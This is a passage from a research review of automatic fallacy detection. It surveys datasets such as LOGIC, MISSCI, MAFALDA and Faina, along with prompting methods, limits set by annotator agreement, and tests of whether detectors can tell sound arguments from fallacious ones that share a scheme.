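Masking the text and describing each fallacy by its general form raised the best score on LOGIC from 53.3 to 58.8 percent in 2022. (The score is micro-F1, which pools the decisions for all fallacy types, so common fallacies count more.) Most of the gain came from the better descriptions. The model scored 56.7 percent with the general forms and unmasked text, but only 44.6 percent with masked text and ordinary fallacy names, well below the model with no masking.

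Content words evidently matter for detecting fallacies. *Boosting Logical Fallacy Reasoning in LLMs via Logical Structure Tree* (2024) describes a method that keeps them and arranges them in a tree by their logical relations, which raised F1 by up to 6.75 points. Masking content words would make the climatologist and the talk-show host indistinguishable and hide the false premise that every bounded sequence converges.

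*Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) returns to patterns, but has language models extract them from LOGIC's examples. This method needs no training, though the researchers acknowledge that LOGIC's simple examples don't cover the full range of fallacies.

### Prompting in one round or several

A language model can also classify fallacies from instructions alone. In the simplest version, the prompt contains the text, a list of fallacies, and perhaps their definitions. *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared this with several multi-round methods, in which the model writes its own definitions, summarises the text or analyses the argument before naming the fallacy.

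Extra rounds mostly helped small models. For example, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 68 to 77 percent on Reddit, while GPT-4 rose from 79 to 81 percent. These are macro-F1 scores, and each multi-round figure comes from whichever method did best on that test, which inflates the apparent gains. On LOGIC, GPT-4 scored 51 percent and a fine-tuned T5 model scored 65 percent. GPT-4 did better on data unlike T5's training sets, including MAFALDA, a small collection that merges earlier datasets, where GPT-4 scored 53 percent and T5 at most 36.

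One method, which was close to argument mining, had the model extract the premises and conclusion, decide whether the premises entailed the conclusion, and then name the fallacy. It ranked last of the seven methods overall. The entailment test may explain this, because the premises of most good everyday arguments don't strictly entail their conclusions either.

### Checking the explanation with a proof assistant

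A model can name the right fallacy for a bad reason. *ForEx* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore translates the model's explanation for its label into Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks proofs. An earlier system, NL2FOL, translated the argument itself into first-order logic and ran a solver on it.

The model first names up to three fallacies in a statement, explains each choice and outlines the explanation as a logical structure. The system turns that outline into Lean code and tries to compile it. If the code doesn't compile, Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the error message and repairs the code, up to four times. It is instructed not to add new logic.

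One statement in the study is "There's very strange things going on on planet Earth right now." A model might call it a faulty generalisation because it draws a broad conclusion from vague evidence. The Lean version contains a rule that vague evidence, an unspecific claim and a broad conclusion together make a faulty generalisation. It assumes that all three conditions hold and derives the label. Lean checks only that the label follows from the rule and the assumptions, not whether the evidence is vague or the rule is a good definition.

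Huang and colleagues tested 15 model configurations on 107 LogicClimate statements. On average, 37 percent of the translations compiled on the first attempt, 91 percent after one repair and nearly 99 percent after four. Only 18 to 24 percent of the models' labels matched the human ones. Some of this mismatch was unavoidable because the models gave more labels than the annotators did. GPT-5 gave 290 labels, and at least 40 percent of them could not have matched, regardless of which labels it chose.

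When a label passes the Lean check but differs from the human label, the researchers treat it as a plausible alternative reading, and some of these labels probably are. But a model could pass with almost any label by writing a suitable rule and assuming its conditions, so passing is weak evidence that the annotators missed something. The translation could still show a judge which assumptions an objection depends on, but this helps only if the judge can tell whether they are true.

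### Misrepresented science

Nearly all of this material comes from public controversies, such as those over elections, climate change and vaccines, and it looks very different from a model's solution to a problem in chemistry or tax law. MISSCI also deals with public controversy, mostly over COVID-19, but it comes closest to technical reasoning because each flaw depends on what a scientific study actually did.

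*Missci* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) started from 527 articles by HealthFeedback, an organisation that works with scientists to check medical claims. Annotators looked for cases where someone had cited a real study to support a false claim. They then reconstructed 184 arguments with 435 gaps between the studies' findings and the claims.

One of the claims is that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The cited study did find that a related drug, chloroquine, reduced infection with a coronavirus. But the researchers had worked with cells in a dish, so the claim needs the further premise that what works in cells works in people, which the annotators labelled a fallacy of composition. The study also used the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak. The claim therefore needs a premise that the two viruses respond alike, labelled a false equivalence. In symbols, an accurate premise p₀ supports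 the false claim c only with the help of one or more fallacious premises f:

{p₀, f₁, …, f<sub>n</sub>} ⇒ c

The arrow here means strong support, a looser standard than entailment. The fallacious premises are usually unstated, and a reader who sees only the claim and the accurate finding can't detect the problem. The reader also has to know that the experiment used cells.

In the main experiment, GPT-4 received the claim, the accurate premise and the detail that exposes the gap. It had to write the missing premise and name the fallacy. Its first label was right for 32 percent of the gaps, and it got at least one gap right in 57 percent of the arguments. When the prompt also included the annotators' version of the missing premise, it named the fallacy correctly 74 to 77 percent of the time.

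The score without that premise is low partly because of the labels. The most common label, the fallacy of exclusion, means ignoring relevant evidence and could apply to almost any gap. In a human evaluation, up to 87 percent of GPT-4's premises plausibly filled the gap, but only about 50 percent also had the right label. A judge would probably care more about the premise than its label. However, much of the difficulty is in finding the detail that matters, and the experiment had already supplied it.

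*Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) made the task more realistic by replacing those paraphrased details with passages from the studies themselves. With the same prompt, GPT-4 Turbo found at least one correct fallacy in 45 percent of arguments, down from 62 percent, even though the researchers still picked out the relevant passages.

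The passages could also make false claims more convincing. GPT-4 accepted about 4 percent of the claims as true when it judged them from memory, and 27 percent when it was given the misrepresented study. The figures for Llama 3 were 8 and 44 percent.

MISSCI contains no accurate claims, so it can't measure false positives. In preliminary tests with true claims from other datasets, the models found fallacies in 85 to 99 percent of the false claims and 78 to 99 percent of the true ones, so a judge would learn very little from such a tool. The models were asked which fallacies applied, not whether there were any, which must have encouraged false alarms.

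Training can make models better at naming fallacies. *MisSynth* (Poliakov and Shvai, 2025) used the 30 MISSCI arguments set aside for development to produce synthetic examples. For each argument, the system retrieved five relevant passages from the cited study and gave them to GPT-5, along with the real argument and its fallacies. GPT-5 then wrote new labeled fallacious premises, about 900 in total, and new pairs of claims and accurate premises. *MisSynth* used this material to fine-tune small models on a laptop.

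Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's macro-F1 on the MISSCI test set from 0.334 to 0.711, and Mistral Small 3.2 reached the highest score, 0.718. GPT-4 had scored between 0.62 and 0.68 in 2024, depending on the prompt. Training on the same labels with meaningless filler text lowered another model's score, so the improvement depended on the content of the examples.

These models still received the fallacious premise and only had to name the type of fallacy. They may also have learned how annotators word each type. After training, Llama 2 13B's score rose from 0.11 to 0.95 on the fallacy of exclusion, the loosest category, but fell from 0.61 to 0.48 on false equivalence. Someone reviewing a model's reasoning would usually have to find the fallacious premise before these models could help.

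### Why the scores don't line up

| Year | Test set | Task | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | LOGIC | Name one of 13 types | Masked text (Jin and colleagues) | micro-F1 0.59 |
| 2024 | LOGIC | Name one of 13 types | Fine-tuned T5 (Pan and colleagues) | macro-F1 0.65 |
| 2024 | CoCoLoFa | Fallacy or not | Fine-tuned BERT (Yeh and colleagues) | F1 0.86 |
| 2024 | *New York Times* comments | Fallacy or not | GPT-4o (Yeh and colleagues) | F1 0.34 |
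| 2025 | US debates, 1960–2020 | Mark and name fallacies | DISPUTool 3.0 (Goffredo and colleagues) | macro-F1 0.74 |
| 2025 | US debates of 2024 | Fallacy or not | RoBERTa baseline, text only (Mancini and colleagues) | F1 0.28 |
| 2025 | US debates of 2024 | Name one of six types | Best entry (Mancini and colleagues) | macro-F1 0.49 |
| 2025 | MISSCI | Name one of nine types, premise given | Fine-tuned Mistral (Poliakov and Shvai) | macro-F1 0.72 |
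| 2026 | LogicClimate sample | Name up to three of 13 types | 15 configurations (Huang and colleagues) | 18–24% of labels match |

The results from 2022 and 2024 are mainly of historical interest, since newer models have replaced the ones tested. Even the recent scores can't be ranked against each other. The two LOGIC scores, 0.59 and 0.65, use different measures, so the difference between them doesn't show how much detectors improved.

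The share of fallacious texts in a test set also has a large effect on detection scores. In CoCoLoFa's test set, 60 percent of the comments contain a fallacy, so a program that flagged every comment would score an F1 of 0.75. BERT's F1 of 0.86 is only 0.11 higher. LOGIC has no sound arguments, so the same program would have perfect precision and recall there.

The datasets define fallacies differently. CoCoLoFa defines an appeal to authority as insisting that a claim is true because a valid expert said so, without other evidence. Its example is someone who accepts evolution because Richard Dawkins, an evolutionary biologist, says it is true. In other datasets, the label covers only appeals to false authorities. An argument that rested only on the climatologist's word would be a fallacy under CoCoLoFa's definition, although it might be acceptable under Walton's critical questions.

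## How far annotators agree, and what limit that sets

Annotators using the same definitions often label the same text differently, so a detector's score is hard to interpret without knowing how closely two people agree on the same task.

### Why competent readers differ

*MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who argues that a favourite candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because they won the last one. A reader who sees no connection between the two elections will call this false causality. Another reader may think that winning once helps by making a candidate better known, and will call it causal oversimplification because the argument ignores everything else that decides an election. Both readers think the argument is bad, and both labels are defensible. If the gold standard contains only one of them, a system that gives the other is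 marked wrong.

Some disagreements are about whether there is a fallacy at all. "Are you for America? Vote for me!" is a false dilemma only if the reader infers an unstated premise that anyone who votes otherwise is against America. Annotators also judge by what they believe about the subject. Those who think COVID-19 spreads on surfaces find a warning to use disinfectant or catch it sensible, while those who think it doesn't see an appeal to fear. Annotators also differ on how frightening or insulting a sentence must be before they label it a fallacy.

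Fallacy types overlap heavily in practice. In *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025), two experts marked fallacies in Italian social media posts. For 16 of the 20 types, at least half of the words marked with that type were also marked with another. One post reports an American study of a mutation that spreads four times faster. Both annotators marked the words "American study" as vague and as an appeal to authority. One marked the rest of the post as evading the burden of proof, and its last few words also as a hasty generalisation. The other marked only the final clause of the rest, as doubt.

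### What the theories leave open

Philosophers also have trouble defining fallacies. In his 1970 book *Fallacies*, Charles Hamblin attacked the standard textbook definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems valid but isn't. Some items on the traditional list aren't arguments, such as the loaded question "Have you stopped cheating?", and arguments that beg the question are valid. Hamblin concluded that the textbooks were passing on a list with no real theory behind it. *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2026) still defines fallacies as arguments that "seem valid but are not", and cites Hamblin's book for that definition.

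Walton judged an argument by its place in a conversation. He defined a fallacy as an argument that falls short of some standard of correctness, seems correct in its context, and obstructs the purpose of the dialogue. Questioning someone's honesty is legitimate in a cross-examination but may be fallacious in a dispute about geology. This dependence on context explains a good deal of the disagreement between annotators, because a single post or quiz item rarely shows what kind of dialogue it came from.

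The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford proposed a Bayesian account in 2007. They treat an argument's strength as a matter of degree, which depends on how far the evidence should change a reader's belief. Take the argument from ignorance, a traditional fallacy: no test has shown that this drug is harmful, so it is safe. Suppose that a safe drug passes every test, a harmful drug passes any one test with probability q, and the reader starts with a probability p that the drug is safe. After n clean tests, the probability that it is safe is

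p / (p + (1 − p)q<sup>n</sup>)

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, one clean test raises the probability to about 0.63, and ten raise it to more than 0.99. The argument has the same form but is weak after one test and strong after ten. A reader who starts at p = 0.1 reaches only 0.16 after one test and 0.95 after ten. Two reasonable annotators could therefore disagree about the same sentence, and each must also choose a cut-off to give a yes-or-no label.

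One objection to the Bayesian account is that it sets no fixed standard, since the verdict depends on what the reader already believed. A Bayesian can reply that this is how evidence works, and that readers with different prior beliefs can still agree on what would strengthen the argument. The account fits some fallacies less well, such as the straw man, which is wrong mainly because it misrepresents an opponent. Walton's theory explains that more naturally.

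In 2015, Maarten Boudry, Fabio Paglieri and Massimo Pigliucci made a more sweeping criticism, which they called the Fallacy Fork. If a fallacy is a demonstrably invalid form of reasoning, real arguments contain very few of them. If the definition is loose enough to fit real arguments, it also fits many reasonable ones, so it no longer separates good arguments from bad ones.

Walton's critical questions offer a partial reply. They help a reader decide what to check, even if the scheme doesn't settle whether the argument is fallacious. But that judgment then depends on the answers, and finding them takes knowledge of the subject. Another reply is that annotators do find thousands of fallacies in real text, though most of these aren't clear-cut. In Faina, a dataset from Ramponi and colleagues, 63 percent of the marked spans are loaded language, appeals to emotion, vagueness or name-calling.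 Circular reasoning accounts for 20 of the 11,064 spans.

In MAFALDA, Helwe and colleagues define a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. Read literally, this covers every inductive argument, including the inference that the sun will rise tomorrow because it always has. It also excludes circular reasoning, which is valid but is on their list of fallacies. They may have meant "entail" more loosely, since researchers in language processing often use the word for whatever a typical reader would infer. That sense is more sensible, but it depends on the reader's judgement, which a strict definition was supposed to replace.

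Faina's guidelines have a similar tension. Annotators are supposed to judge whether an argument is invalid and ignore whether its statements are true. But a slippery slope doesn't count as a fallacy if the predicted consequence is plausible and supported by evidence, and an annotator can't decide that without knowing some facts.

### Published agreement

Helwe and colleagues collected agreement figures from earlier datasets, including Habernal and colleagues' 2018 study of personal attacks on Reddit. The table adds the figures for Faina. Krippendorff's alpha (α) corrects for chance much as kappa does. Gamma (γ) also corrects for chance, and it handles spans that can differ in length and overlap. A variant, γ<sub>cat</sub>, measures agreement only on the labels.

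| Texts | What the annotators decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments (2018) | Personal attack or not | κ = 0.79 |
| Reddit comments (2021) | Whether one named fallacy is present | κ = 0.52 (0.38 to 0.64 by type) |
| US presidential debates (2022) | Fallacy type, for a subset of fallacies | α = 0.46 to 0.60 |
| Propaganda in news (2019) | Spans and techniques, before reconciliation | γ = 0.26 |
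| Propaganda in news (2019) | The same, after reconciliation | γ = 0.60 |
| Faina (2025) | Spans, after discussion | γ = 0.62 |
| Faina (2025) | Labels on spans, after discussion | γ<sub>cat</sub> = 0.54 |

The rows use different agreement coefficients that aren't interchangeable, so small differences between them are not meaningful. Still, agreement was highest when annotators answered only one question about one familiar fallacy, and lowest when they had to find and name many techniques without discussing them with each other.

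The two propaganda rows also show how much agreement depends on when researchers measure it. Agreement measured after reconciliation fairly describes the finished labels, but it isn't evidence that two people would reach the same verdict independently, because the annotators have talked by then.

Ramponi and colleagues tried to separate careless errors from real differences of interpretation. Their annotators worked through the posts in five rounds and met after each one to correct the errors, but they kept the differences of interpretation. This took about 380 hours of work for 1,440 posts. Agreement before discussion rose over the rounds as the annotators learned how the others read the guidelines. Agreement after discussion stayed at about the same level in every round, between 0.6 and 0.7 for spans and between 0.5 and 0.6 for labels, which suggests that the remaining disagreement wasn't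 due to carelessness.

Most of that disagreement was about where the fallacies were, since agreement fell only a little when annotators also had to name them. Agreement was highest for doubt and slogans (0.71 each) and lowest for vagueness (0.37) and cherry-picking (0.34). To recognise cherry-picking, an annotator has to know what evidence the writer left out.

### A test with several right answers

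Helwe and colleagues responded to disagreement by allowing more than one correct answer. They merged four datasets, discarded the old labels, and annotated 200 texts: 124 from Reddit, 59 from the LOGIC collection and 17 from political debates. They discussed every fallacious span and either agreed on one label or recorded several as acceptable. This took 130 hours of work. Some toy examples took less than a minute, while a real dispute could take half an hour.

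Of 203 marked spans, 65 have at least two acceptable labels. The election argument has two, and a system gets full credit for either. The acceptable labels for a span can also include "no fallacy", in which case a system loses no recall by leaving the span unflagged and no precision by flagging it with another acceptable label.

The new and original annotations shared a fallacy, or both had none, in only 71.5 percent of the texts. Much of the difference comes from changes to the list of fallacy types, and some comes from how the Reddit dataset defined its "no fallacy" class.

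Four people who hadn't built the dataset then annotated 20 of the texts, marking each fallacy they found and naming its type. Helwe and colleagues scored these annotations at three levels: whether a passage is fallacious, which of three broad categories it belongs to (emotion, credibility or logic), and which specific fallacy it commits.

| Annotator | Answer key | Fallacy or not | Broad category | Specific type |
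|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | MAFALDA, 200 texts | 0.435 | 0.061 | 0.010 |
| GPT-3.5 | MAFALDA, 200 texts | 0.627 | 0.201 | 0.138 |
| Four people, average | MAFALDA, 20 texts | 0.749 | 0.352 | 0.186 |
| The other three people, average | One person's labels, best case at each level | 0.696 | 0.310 | 0.144 |

All of these are F1 scores. People matched the answer key fairly well on whether a passage was fallacious but very poorly on which fallacy it was, even though the key often accepted several answers. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 20 texts.

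Helwe and colleagues take the last row as evidence that their gold standard is better than any one person's labels. It may be, but some of its advantage comes from accepting several answers, which makes it easier to match than a key that accepts only one.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date. Pan and colleagues later found that GPT-4 scored 53 percent on MAFALDA, but it only had to name the fallacies, not find them. Its score therefore isn't directly comparable with GPT-3.5's, and it doesn't show that GPT-4 beat the four people, who had to do both.

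MAFALDA's labels don't transfer easily to other datasets. In *TiGRO at FadeIT*, Atzeni, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added MAFALDA's examples to the training data for a detector of fallacies in Italian posts. The English originals made no noticeable difference, and an Italian translation made the detector worse. The researchers suggest this is because the texts are written in a different style and the two datasets define the fallacies differently.

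### Two gold standards

Faina keeps both annotators' labels as equally valid. Ramponi and Tonelli used the dataset for FadeIT, a 2026 competition in which seven teams submitted 25 sets of predictions. Systems were trained on 1,152 posts and tested on another 288. For each post, they had to list which of the 20 fallacy types it contained or, in a harder task, mark the exact spans. The organisers scored every system against each annotator separately and averaged the results.

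Atzeni and colleagues won the post-level task with a micro-F1 of 56.4 percent, using a fine-tuned encoder trained on both tasks together. Another version of their system had the best strict score for spans, 42.1 percent, which counted only the exact fallacy type. The official span ranking gave half credit for a closely related type, and a different team won it with 50.9 percent.

No single list of labels can fully match two annotators who disagree, so some of the 44 points missing from a score of 56 percent may come from their disagreement rather than from the system's errors.

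### The best possible score

Suppose two annotators each assign n labels and share s of them. If we treat one annotator's labels as predictions and the other's as the gold standard, precision and recall both equal s/n, so F1 does too. We call this mutual F1 x.

Now suppose that a system gives a single set of labels, and that its score is the average of its F1 against each annotator. Let a be the number of its labels that both annotators chose, u the number that exactly one chose, and w the number that neither chose. The average score works out as

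(2a + u) / (n + a + u + w)

Labels that neither annotator chose only increase the denominator, so the best system predicts none of them. Adding a label that both chose always raises the score. Adding a label that only one chose also raises it if a is less than n, which is true whenever the annotators disagree. The best system therefore predicts every label that either annotator chose, which is the union of the two sets.

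The union contains a = xn shared labels and u = 2(1 − x)n labels from one annotator only. Substituting these gives the ceiling:

2n / (3n − xn) = 2 / (3 − x)

The table compares this with two other strategies, copying one annotator and predicting only the labels that both chose.

| Mutual F1 (x) | Predict the union | Copy one annotator | Predict shared labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
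| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even if the annotators never agreed on a label, the ceiling would be two-thirds. The winning score is below that, so disagreement alone can't explain it. The ceiling for spans is also at least about two-thirds, because a system that marked both annotators' spans would find every span each of them marked, and about half of its marks would match either annotator's. The best strict span score, 0.42, is well below that.

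Finding the actual ceiling takes a value for x. Faina's γ and γ<sub>cat</sub> won't do, because they correct for chance and F1 doesn't. But two of the teams published counts for the 1,152 training posts that are enough to work it out. In Fenu and Atzori's *Unica at FadeIT*, the counts for the 20 types add up to 6,621 post-level labels from the two annotators together. Atzeni and colleagues counted 4,124 after merging duplicates. The difference, 2,497, is the number of labels that both annotators chose, so

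x = 2 × 2,497 / 6,621 ≈ 0.75

and the ceiling is 2 / (3 − 0.75), or about 0.89. The two annotators assigned slightly different numbers of labels, 2.79 and 2.96 per post on average, but allowing for that doesn't change the result to two decimal places.

On these figures, label disagreement accounts for about 11 of the winning system's 44 missing points, and the system's own errors account for the other 33. The estimate assumes that the annotators agreed about as well on the test posts as on the training posts, which is likely, because the organisers balanced the two sets by label, topic and date.

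The ceiling is generous, since reaching it would mean predicting every label that only one annotator chose. Some of those choices probably depended on mood or attention, which a system can't predict from the text. A more realistic target is the 0.75 that one annotator would score against the other, and the best system is still 19 points below it. Even that is somewhat high as a measure of human ability, because these two annotators compared their labels after every round and corrected their slips. A newcomer with the same guidelines would presumably match them less well.

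The winning team trained its system on the union of the two sets of labels and found that this improved every architecture it tried. The system scored 58.7 percent against the second annotator and 54.1 percent against the first, which Atzeni and colleagues attributed to noisier labels from the first. Part of the gap arises because the second annotator assigned more labels, so even a perfect copy of the union would score about three points higher against that annotator.

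A system that predicts each annotator's labels separately could in principle exceed the ceiling by learning their individual habits. *Label at FadeIT* (Labruna and Papadopulos, 2026) used a language model to rate each post from 1 to 10 for every fallacy, and a small neural network to turn the ratings into separate predictions for the two annotators. The system reached only 39 percent on the test posts, so this approach is still far from exceeding the ceiling.

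### Where the systems fall short

The same counts give a mutual F1 for each fallacy type, which can be compared with the test scores that Ramponi and Tonelli report. The table shows the winning system and the best one built on a large language model, by Fenu and Atzori. Their system prompted a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family with similar posts and their labels.

| Fallacy | Annotators' mutual F1 | Fine-tuned encoder | Prompted GPT-5 family |
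|---|---|---|---|
| Slogan | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Doubt | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Appeal to emotion | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Ad hominem | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Loaded language | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Appeal to authority | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| Slippery slope | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Causal oversimplification | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Straw man | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| False analogy | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
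| Cherry-picking | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The annotators agreed about appeals to authority almost as well as about loaded language, but the winning system did well on loaded language and found hardly any appeals to authority. Disagreement over labels can't explain that difference, and it explains little of the failure on straw men. Even for cherry-picking, where the annotators agreed least, the ceiling set by their level of agreement is 0.79.

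Rarity explains some of it. Loaded language appears in 61 percent of the training posts and straw men in 5 percent, so the encoder had few examples of the rare types to learn from, and the test scores for those types depend on a handful of posts. The GPT-5 model, which didn't have to learn the fallacies from the training posts, did better on most of the rare types, though it also missed every straw man.

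The common types are also easier to spot from the wording. Atzeni and colleagues trained a much simpler linear classifier on a numerical summary of each post. It scored 47 percent overall on their development posts, compared with the winning system's 54 percent. Its correct answers all came from five of the 20 types: loaded language, appeals to emotion, name-calling, doubt and vagueness. A respectable overall score on this test can therefore come almost entirely from noticing heated or evasive language, which is of little use to someone checking a calmly written technical argument.

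### Telling the judge that a label is disputed

A judge may not need the right label. In the election example, either label would point to the same weak inference, and people in the MAFALDA study agreed far more on whether a passage was fallacious than on which fallacy it was. Cases are harder when one competent reader sees a fallacy and another sees none. A detector that reports a confident "yes" in those cases doesn't show the judge that readers disagree. It would be more useful if it could estimate how many people would agree with the flag.

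Current training methods may make models worse at predicting how much annotators will disagree. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict what share of human annotators would apply a label. The tasks were detecting hate speech, recognising emotions and choosing the more helpful of two chatbot answers. They compared DeepSeek-R1 models, which learned to reason by working on problems with checkable answers, with ordinary chat models of the same size.

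On items that had split the annotators, the reasoning models came closer to the true split in only 18 percent of comparisons. Giving them more time to reason didn't reliably help, but ordinary chat models usually improved when told to think step by step. On a random sample, where people mostly agreed, the reasoning models had a modest advantage on the same measure.

The tasks didn't include fallacies, and these models are no longer current, so the result may not hold for fallacy detection or for newer models. It fits the way the models were trained, since training on problems with one checkable answer gives a model no practice in recognising when people could reasonably give two. Showing the judge several independent human or model verdicts would avoid relying on one model's estimate, but it would help only if those verdicts varied for the same reasons people's do.

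## Whether detectors can tell a bad argument from a good one of the same pattern

Running several detectors is little better than running one if they all react to the same surface pattern. Reacting to the pattern alone is a problem for oversight because most steps in a capable model's reasoning are sound, and many sound steps follow the same scheme as some fallacy. A model that relies on a medical guideline is appealing to authority, and one that infers from 500 test runs that a program works is generalising from a sample. A detector that recognised these schemes but couldn't judge whether the model had used them well would mostly flag good reasoning.

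Testing for this weakness takes sound arguments that look like fallacies, preferably paired with the fallacies they resemble.

### Seven pairs of arguments

In *Detecting Argumentative Fallacies in the Wild*, Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2023) wrote 14 short arguments, two for each of seven argumentation schemes. One argument in each pair satisfies all of its scheme's critical questions, and the other fails at least one. For expert opinion, the sound argument cites a professor of virology who said that viruses can spread by sneezing. The fallacious one calls Stephen Hawking an expert on AI and cites him on the danger AI poses to humanity. The wording doesn't reveal the flaw, so a reader has to know that Hawking was a physicist.

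They tested GPT-4 without training it for the task, and a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on Reddit comments and presidential debates. Each model had to name one of four fallacies or answer "none". In a second version of the task, it only had to say whether there was a fallacy. The counts below come from the models' published verdicts.

| Model and task | Sound arguments flagged (of 7) | Fallacious arguments flagged (of 7) | Pairs told apart (of 7) |
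|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, name the fallacy | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| RoBERTa, fallacy or not | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4, name the fallacy | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| GPT-4, fallacy or not | 2 | 7 | 5 |

On an ordinary test set from the same sources as its training data, RoBERTa scored a macro-F1 of 0.80 for deciding whether a text was fallacious, and GPT-4 scored 0.51. On the pairs, GPT-4 did better than RoBERTa. Some of RoBERTa's 0.80 may have come from how the data was sourced. Every debate excerpt was a fallacy and all the sound examples came from Reddit, so RoBERTa could gain points just by recognising how politicians talk.

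GPT-4 did much better when it didn't have to name a fallacy. When it had to name one, it classified a sound argument based on the agreement of most climate scientists as an appeal to authority. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence attribute this error to the word "scientist", since the argument relies on how many people hold the view.

With only seven pairs, a single verdict changes the result a lot, and at least one label is doubtful. One argument labelled as sound concludes that a car salesman's argument for petrol cars being more reliable is not valid, because the salesman drives an electric one. The choice of car is a reason to doubt the salesman's sincerity, but it doesn't show that petrol cars are less reliable. GPT-4 flagged this argument, which seems defensible.

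### What the benchmarks count as sound

Singh and colleagues, whose study included the climatologist and talk-show host examples, also tested this weakness on a larger scale. They first examined what existing benchmarks use as examples of sound arguments. These are usually in a class called "none", which holds whatever the dataset's builders didn't label as a fallacy.

Two annotators sorted 183 "none" items from four benchmarks:

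| Kind of item | CoCoLoFa | Reddit | MAFALDA | Argotario | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound argument with the scheme of a listed fallacy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Argument with some other pattern | 28 | 17 | 29 | 21 | 95 |
| Not an argument | 1 | 12 | 33 | 39 | 85 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 63 | 60 | 183 |

Only three of the 183 items would test whether a detector can tell a good use of a scheme from a bad one. Such items are clearly rare, but the exact number is uncertain because when one annotator put an item in that category, the other agreed only about half the time before they discussed it. The researchers also searched the benchmarks for promising examples and found 25 candidates, and the annotators confirmed 10 of them.

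A false-positive rate measured on these classes therefore shows mainly how well a detector separates fallacies from plain opinions, fragments and unrelated kinds of argument. A detector could make this distinction well by recognising argument schemes alone.

Results on CoCoLoFa's test set suggest that recognising an argument's scheme is easier than telling whether the argument is fallacious. When a fine-tuned ModernBERT classifier misclassified a fallacious comment, it labelled the comment "none" in 77 percent of cases and as the wrong fallacy in the rest. These errors were all on fallacious comments, so they don't show that the classifier flags sound arguments too often.

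### Building the missing arguments

Singh and colleagues built a collection called Scheme Foils to measure that. They took fallacious comments of eight types and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write two new arguments for each comment, on the same topic and similar in length and tone.

Suppose the original comment says that two friends had trouble with heat pumps, so heat pumps are unreliable. The matched argument keeps the scheme and the conclusion but answers the critical question, perhaps by replacing the two friends with a large survey of owners. The wrong-scheme argument is also meant to be sound, but uses a different scheme, such as citing a heating engineer. Gemini wrote both from scratch because editing the original would have kept some of its wording, which might affect a classifier's output.

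A second model, DeepSeek, then checked the results. It discarded 128 of the matched CoCoLoFa arguments, nearly all because they no longer followed the intended scheme, and 58 of the wrong-scheme ones. That left 655 matched and 738 wrong-scheme arguments, plus 387 matched and 389 wrong-scheme arguments built from Reddit comments.

The wrong-scheme arguments are a control. If a classifier flags matched arguments only because they are machine-written or more polished than ordinary comments, it should flag the wrong-scheme ones about as often. The study's main measure is therefore how much more often a detector gives the original fallacy's label (hasty generalisation in the heat pump example) to a matched argument than to a wrong-scheme one. The table's last column gives this type-specific gap in percentage points.

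| Detector | Benchmark's own sound class, flagged | Matched arguments, flagged | Type-specific gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained on CoCoLoFa | 16.6% | 58.9% | 40.9 |
| RoBERTa, trained on CoCoLoFa | 19.7% | 70.4% | 48.5 |
| ModernBERT, trained and tested on Reddit | 5.7% | 62.0% | 32.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 53.9% | 66.6% | 45.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 24.1% | 37.6% | 31.0 |
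| Qwen3.6-27B, prompted | 32.5% | 33.0% | 25.5 |

ModernBERT gave the original fallacy's label to about 41 percent of the matched arguments and 0.4 percent of the wrong-scheme ones. The difference can't be due to machine writing. Unfamiliar text doesn't explain it either, because the increase over the native rate was even larger for the model trained and tested on Reddit.

The classifier also flagged 93.5 percent of the wrong-scheme arguments, and it gave 85.9 percent of them the fallacy that belongs to the scheme they really use. For example, it would typically label an argument that cited a qualified engineer as an appeal to authority. Singh and colleagues conclude that the classifier has learned to recognise schemes but not to tell whether an argument uses them correctly.

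That conclusion goes slightly too far. A pure scheme recogniser should have labelled both sets with about the same consistency, but the detector gave the expected label to 41 percent of the matched arguments and 86 percent of the wrong-scheme ones. It may have a limited ability to tell whether an argument answers its critical question. Or the wrong-scheme arguments may display their schemes more plainly. The two sets also differ in a little more than their schemes. Gemini was told to check that a reader would identify the target scheme in the wrong-scheme arguments, and it could give them a different conclusion from the original. DeepSeek never checked whether these arguments answered their critical questions.

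The effect also varied by fallacy. The type-specific gap ranged from 73 points down to about 11 for appeals to nature, where the word "natural" may act as a cue. On a smaller set built from Argotario, ModernBERT flagged 79 percent of the sound appeals to authority but only 3 of 44 sound generalisations.

### Are the constructed arguments really sound?

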